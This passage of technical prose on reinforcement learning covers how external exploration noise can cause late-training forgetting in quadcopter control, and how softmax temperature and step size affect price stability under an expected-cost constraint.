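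Noise can also do harm late in training. *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (2025) compares several ways of exploring with a simulated quadcopter. A random policy with an automatically tuned entropy bonus learned smoothly and kept its performance. When the researchers added external noise to its actions, it still reached an optimal policy but then began to lose what it had learned. An agent with a deterministic policy and a low level of external noise did the same. These results come from one task, so they only weakly support the paper's conclusion that external noise causes this forgetting. They are still a reason to save the best policy found during training.

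Under a limit on expected cost, the designer has to reduce exploration without removing the policy's own randomness. Decreasing ε can do this if the underlying policy already mixes actions in the right proportions, because it removes only the additional random choices.

With softmax, the temperature also stabilises the price. In the two-action problem at a temperature of 0.5, raising the price from 0.98 to 1.03 lowers the probability of the costly action only from 51% to 48.5%, so the price can settle at 1, with the policy choosing each action half the time. For prices close to 1, this works as long as the temperature is above η/8, where η is the step size. For a step size of 0.1, that limit is 0.0125. Below the limit, the policy reacts so strongly to small changes in price that it flips between the two actions again. A designer who lowers the temperature therefore has to reduce the step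 size too.
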